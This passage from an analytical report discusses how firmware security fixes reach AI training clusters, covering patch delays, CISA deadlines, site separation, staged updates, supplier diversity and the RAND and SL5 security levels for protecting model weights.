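1. The upstream project, such as EDK II or OpenBMC, writes the fix and adds it to the public code.
2. A firmware vendor, such as AMI, adds it to its own version of the code and sends that to its customers.
3. The server maker builds new firmware for each affected model, tests it on that hardware, signs it and releases it.
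4. The operator tests the release, finds a time to install it and checks that every server has it.

A fix for AMI's own code starts at the second step of this route, and a company that builds its own OpenBMC can skip the second and third steps.

A server maker may sell dozens of models and has to decide which to repair first. The operator may not know which servers need the fix. OpenBMC's security group noted in 2023 that the project had begun to publish advisories on GitHub, but an advisory about shared code does not usually list the products that contain it. Dell advises customters to install every new BMC and BIOS release, even if the release notes mention no security fix. Customers who do this avoid missing an unannounced repair but have to update more often.

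Only a few of these delays have figures:

| Case | What the delay covers | Length |
|---|---|---|
| EDK II network-boot flaw | Upstream fix to HPE's fixed builds | About four weeks |
| Linux kernel flaws on Pixel phones | Upstream fix to phone firmware | Median of 181 days |
| NVIDIAScape | NVIDIA's fix to installation at some GPU clouds | Still missing after a year |
| HPE controllers infected with iLOBleed | HP's patch to installation by the owners | Still missing after four years |

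The last two rows describe operators who were late, so they show how long delays can get, not how long they usually are. None of the four cases measures how long a BMC fix takes to reach a typical AI cluster.

Operators can act faster when they don't need new firmware. Nanos and colleagues found that a GPU cloud was exposing information about its customers, including a national intelligence agency, and the provider fixed the problem within a week.

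The server maker's and operator's delays add up. If the server maker takes 28 days after the public fix and the operator takes another 21, the server is exposed for 49 days. If the operator cuts its own delay to three days, the server is still exposed for 31.

### Why updates wait for training runs

An operator can often update a BMC while the host keeps working, but new UEFI firmware takes effect only when the host restarts. In a large training run, restarting one server usually stops the whole job, which then resumes from its last checkpoint.

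Suppose a cluster has 576 servers, an update takes an hour, and the run loses ten minutes of work each time it stops. Updating every server at once would lose 70 minutes. If 72 of the servers were spares, the operator could instead update those, swap them in for 72 others, and repeat until every server was updated. The run would stop seven times and again lose 70 minutes in total. With only eight spares, it would stop 71 times and lose almost 12 hours.

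Updating in groups therefore causes little disruption only if the cluster has many spares, and 72 spares are an eighth of the cluster. An operator without that many has a strong reason to delay the update until the run ends, which may be weeks away. Servers that answer users' requests are easier to update, because other copies of the model can take over the work.

### Advance notice and inventories

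Under an embargo, the people who know about a flaw keep it secret until an agreed date so that makers can prepare a fix. NVIDIA has a programme that tells selected companies about undisclosed flaws, and Nanos and colleagues recommend that GPU clouds join it. A member can test the update in advance and install it on the day the flaw becomes public, which is when other operators and attackers learn of it.

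Embargoes commonly last 90 days, although AMD recently required 124 from one researcher. runZero is releasing details of the BMC flaws from Moore's research as each disclosure deadline expires. A long embargo gives makers more time, but an attacker who finds the same flaw also has longer to use it before operators know about it.

Because AI makes it more likely that several people will find the same bug independently, Linus Torvalds calls handling AI-detected bugs on a private list "a waste of time for everybody". That may be right for the Linux kernel, where maintainers can publish a fix quickly. It is less convincing for server firmware, because even if a flaw were published at once, operators would still have to wait for the server maker to build an update. A shorter embargo, with notice to operators as well as makers, seems a better compromise.

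A component inventory shortens a different part of the delay by listing the code inside each product. An operator who hears of a flaw in MegaRAC or EDK II can then look up which servers contain that code, whatever their brand. To be useful, the list has to include versions and the maker's changes, because a maker may patch an old version without adopting the new one.

SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that compares a cluster's software and some of its firmware with a daily updated list of minimum safe versions. The tool checks only what a customer can see from inside the machine, so it cannot replace the provider's own inventory of BMCs.

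### The three-day deadline

CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), issued on 10 June, sets deadlines for repairing flaws in the computer systems of US civilian agencies. The deadline depends on four questions: whether attackers are known to have used the flaw, whether the system is exposed to the public internet, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the result for all 16 combinations:

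| Flaw and system | Not automatable, partial control | Not automatable, total control | Automatable, partial control | Automatable, total control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known attacks, not public | Next major upgrade | Next major upgrade | 60 days | 60 days |
| No known attacks, public | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Known attacks, not public | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
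| Known attacks, public | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check |

The forensic check is a quick examination of the system for signs that an intruder has already used the flaw.

A newly published login bypass in a BMC would probably count as automatable and as giving attackers total control. If the BMC were on a private management network, the agency would have 60 days to fix the flaw. That deadline would fall to three days if CISA then added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. The EDK II flaw is not in the catalogue. If CISA judges that attackers cannot reliably automate it, the fix for a server off the public internet could wait until the server's next major upgrade.

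These rules suit ordinary office systems better than AI clusters. "Public" refers to networks such as the internet, so a BMC network that a GPU cloud's tenants can reach might not count as public. The shortest deadline for private systems also depends on someone detecting an attack, and owners often fail to notice attacks on BMCs.

The directive's direct reach is narrow. Like CISA's 2023 directive on management interfaces, it excludes national security systems. According to VulnCheck, it does cover systems that someone else operates on an agency's behalf. The directive does not bind contractors, but agencies must review their contracts with them, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026).

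Agencies must meet the deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is making its own matching rules compulsory by the same date, so a GPU cloud that sells to the government through FedRAMP will have to follow them. The directive is only advice for a company training models in its own data centre. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, encouraging "all partners to adopt similar actions".

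### Keeping sites apart

Until the fix arrives, an operator can keep an intruder from using what they steal at one site to break into another by giving each site its own administrator accounts, BMC passwords and encryption keys. One person can still manage several sites, but needs a separate login for each. Otherwise, one stolen credential could open several sites, as happened at Hugging Face.

The sites' management networks should not connect to one another. Central staff who need access can go through a gateway at each site that checks their identity separately. Central monitoring can continue if each site sends its data out through a link that accepts no commands.

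Suppliers' access needs similar limits. A maker's support staff may ask for permanent remote access to every cluster they have installed. The operator can instead give them access to one site for one job, record what they do, and remove the access afterwards. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes a reported breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached the company's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. The breach did not involve firmware, but giving a contractor similar access to BMCs could expose every site the contractor serves.

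An operator should also be able to cut remote management in an emergency. During an intrusion through the control plane, staff may have to disconnect all sites before they know which ones the intruder has entered. Running jobs send their traffic over other networks, so they could continue unless they need a central service for storage keys or logins. Staff at each site would need a local console and emergency accounts that work without the central login service.

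The operator has to rehearse cutting the links, since a forgotten dependency could stop every job. The switch that cuts them also needs protection from intruders, who could use it to lock out the staff.

Separation takes more staff time because administrators have to repeat work at each site, and a fault that affects all sites takes longer to correct. It also leaves the same flaw at every site, so an intruder who finds a separate path into each can reuse the exploit.

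### Sending out updates in stages

A central update system can install a repair at every site within hours, but an intruder who takes it over can reach every site just as quickly. Signature checks would limit what the intruder could install, but might still allow a downgrade to an older signed version. A company that builds and signs its own firmware faces a further risk, because an intruder with its signing key could produce updates that all its servers accept.

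Local approval reduces this danger. The central system offers an update, and staff at each site check it against a hash from a separate source, then decide when to install it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on model weights. An operator could apply the same rule to any update that goes to more than one site.

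Even a genuine update can contain a mistake that stops servers from starting. Operators can contain this by updating in stages. Suppose 20 sites receive an update in groups of one, three, six and ten:

| Time between groups | Last group starts | Site-days spent waiting | Sites hit by a fault that appears after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | 0 | 20 |
| One day | Day 3 | 45 | 20 |
| Three days | Day 9 | 135 | 10 |

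A site-day is one site left unrepaired for one day. If groups of sites are repaired three days apart, a fault in the repair that appears on the first day reaches only one site. But the ten sites in the last group keep the original flaw for nine days, which would miss a three-day deadline.

The right interval therefore depends on whether attackers are already using the flaw. If they are, the operator might update all the most exposed sites first and accept a greater risk of a faulty release. The first group should include each server model in use, or the trial will miss faults that affect only one of them.

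Staging protects less against a deliberate attack. An intruder could write a malicious update that does nothing until every site has installed it.

### Buying different firmware

An operator could also use different firmware at different sites, so that one flaw reaches only some of them. The extra complexity "could ultimately lead to mistakes and unauthorized configurations", according to the NIST control on this subject, which Thiergart and colleagues reproduce. They give no figure for the cost, but an operator would need separate test machines, spare parts and update procedures for each kind of firmware. Using a different accelerator would cost more, because engineers would also have to adapt the training software.

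The benefit depends on how the two products are combined. Suppose each has an independent 5% chance of a serious flaw. If an intruder has to get through both, they need both to be flawed, and the chance of that is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. If half the servers use each product, the chance that at least some servers are flawed is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Compared with using one product everywhere, this split makes it less likely that every server fails, but more likely that an intruder gets in somewhere.

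Thiergart and colleagues use the first arrangement for links between sites. They require two encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. An operator could protect BMCs in the same way, without replacing any servers, by putting a gateway from another manufacturer in front of the management network. An intruder would then have to defeat two different products.

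Servers from different brands may still share much of their technology, including ASPEED's chips, EDK II, IPMI and NVIDIA's management software. Evidence from independently written programs also suggests that separate products will share some mistakes. For most operators, money for diversity is probably better spent on a second barrier in front of the BMCs than on a second brand of server.

### RAND's five security levels

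RAND (2024) proposed five levels of protection for model weights, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Security updates on production systems within 21 days, including firmware |
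| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Machines used only for weights, and a software inventory |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits on data leaving, and audits of the source code behind hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, and strict limits on suppliers |

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and describe the measures as informed estimates, not a certification standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed on the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. The levels cover only theft of weights, so a site could reach a high level and still be vulnerable to an attack that shuts it down.

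RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapted the five levels to research ideas, which are harder to contain than weights because someone can pass one on in a brief conversation.

### What the highest level requires

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes engineers and security staff from AI companies, began work on SL5, the top security level, in March 2025. Its draft standard covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues, who wrote the draft, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people and up to $1 billion, and they aim to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. Unlike RAND in 2024, they also want to protect systems against sabotage and loss of service.

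The main network would have no connection to outside networks. Inside it, smaller zones called weight enclaves would hold the models. Each enclave would stay within one building and have no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks. An exploit used in one enclave would have no direct path to the next. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this would make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

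Hardware would also limit how fast data can leave an enclave. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate RAND gives as an example for a single server, a terabyte would take about 285 years to copy out. The limit works whichever flaw the intruder uses, but only if it covers every way out, including the management network.

The standard's firmware requirements focus on accelerators. These must accept only code that the manufacturer has signed, prove which firmware they are running, and keep the host out of their memory even if an intruder controls the host. Buyers must test a sample before accepting a delivery. These measures would protect weights from many attacks that start at a BMC, but every site would still trust the same manufacturer's signing key.

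The draft has no requirements specific to BMCs and leaves start-up checks on components other than accelerators to existing government frameworks. It would require operators to list their suppliers, inspect hardware for tampering, pass security requirements down to subcontractors, and use several suppliers where the market allows. Operators would also have to assess updates before installing them. On an isolated network, this could leave a known flaw in place for longer, but the isolation would make the flaw much harder to reach.

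### How near current sites are

The United States has no finished government standard for high-security AI data centres. According to ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for one, with the defence department, intelligence agencies and NIST among those leading the work. NIST released a draft a year later, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), open for public comment until 25 September. The law firm Wiley describes it in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations.

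To address a gap in control-plane security, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting from NIST's existing controls for high-impact systems, then recording where management networks and the connections between accelerators need extra protection.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3. This is a commentator's estimate, and outsiders cannot properly check it because the companies keep many of their security measures secret. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice falls short of SL5 and that, on the present path, companies will probably automate AI research before reaching SL5.

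The chips are part of the reason. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, used in the DGX B300, rely on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify code, but the standard requires the accelerator to do both itself. Chip makers need years to add such functions, so buyers have to ask for them long before they order.

Some GPU clouds are much further behind on patching. A provider that had not installed the NVIDIAScape fix after a year would miss RAND's 21-day limit for SL2, a level meant to stop only opportunistic attackers. A leading AI company that rents servers from such a provider could have excellent security in its own offices and still train its models at a site below SL2.
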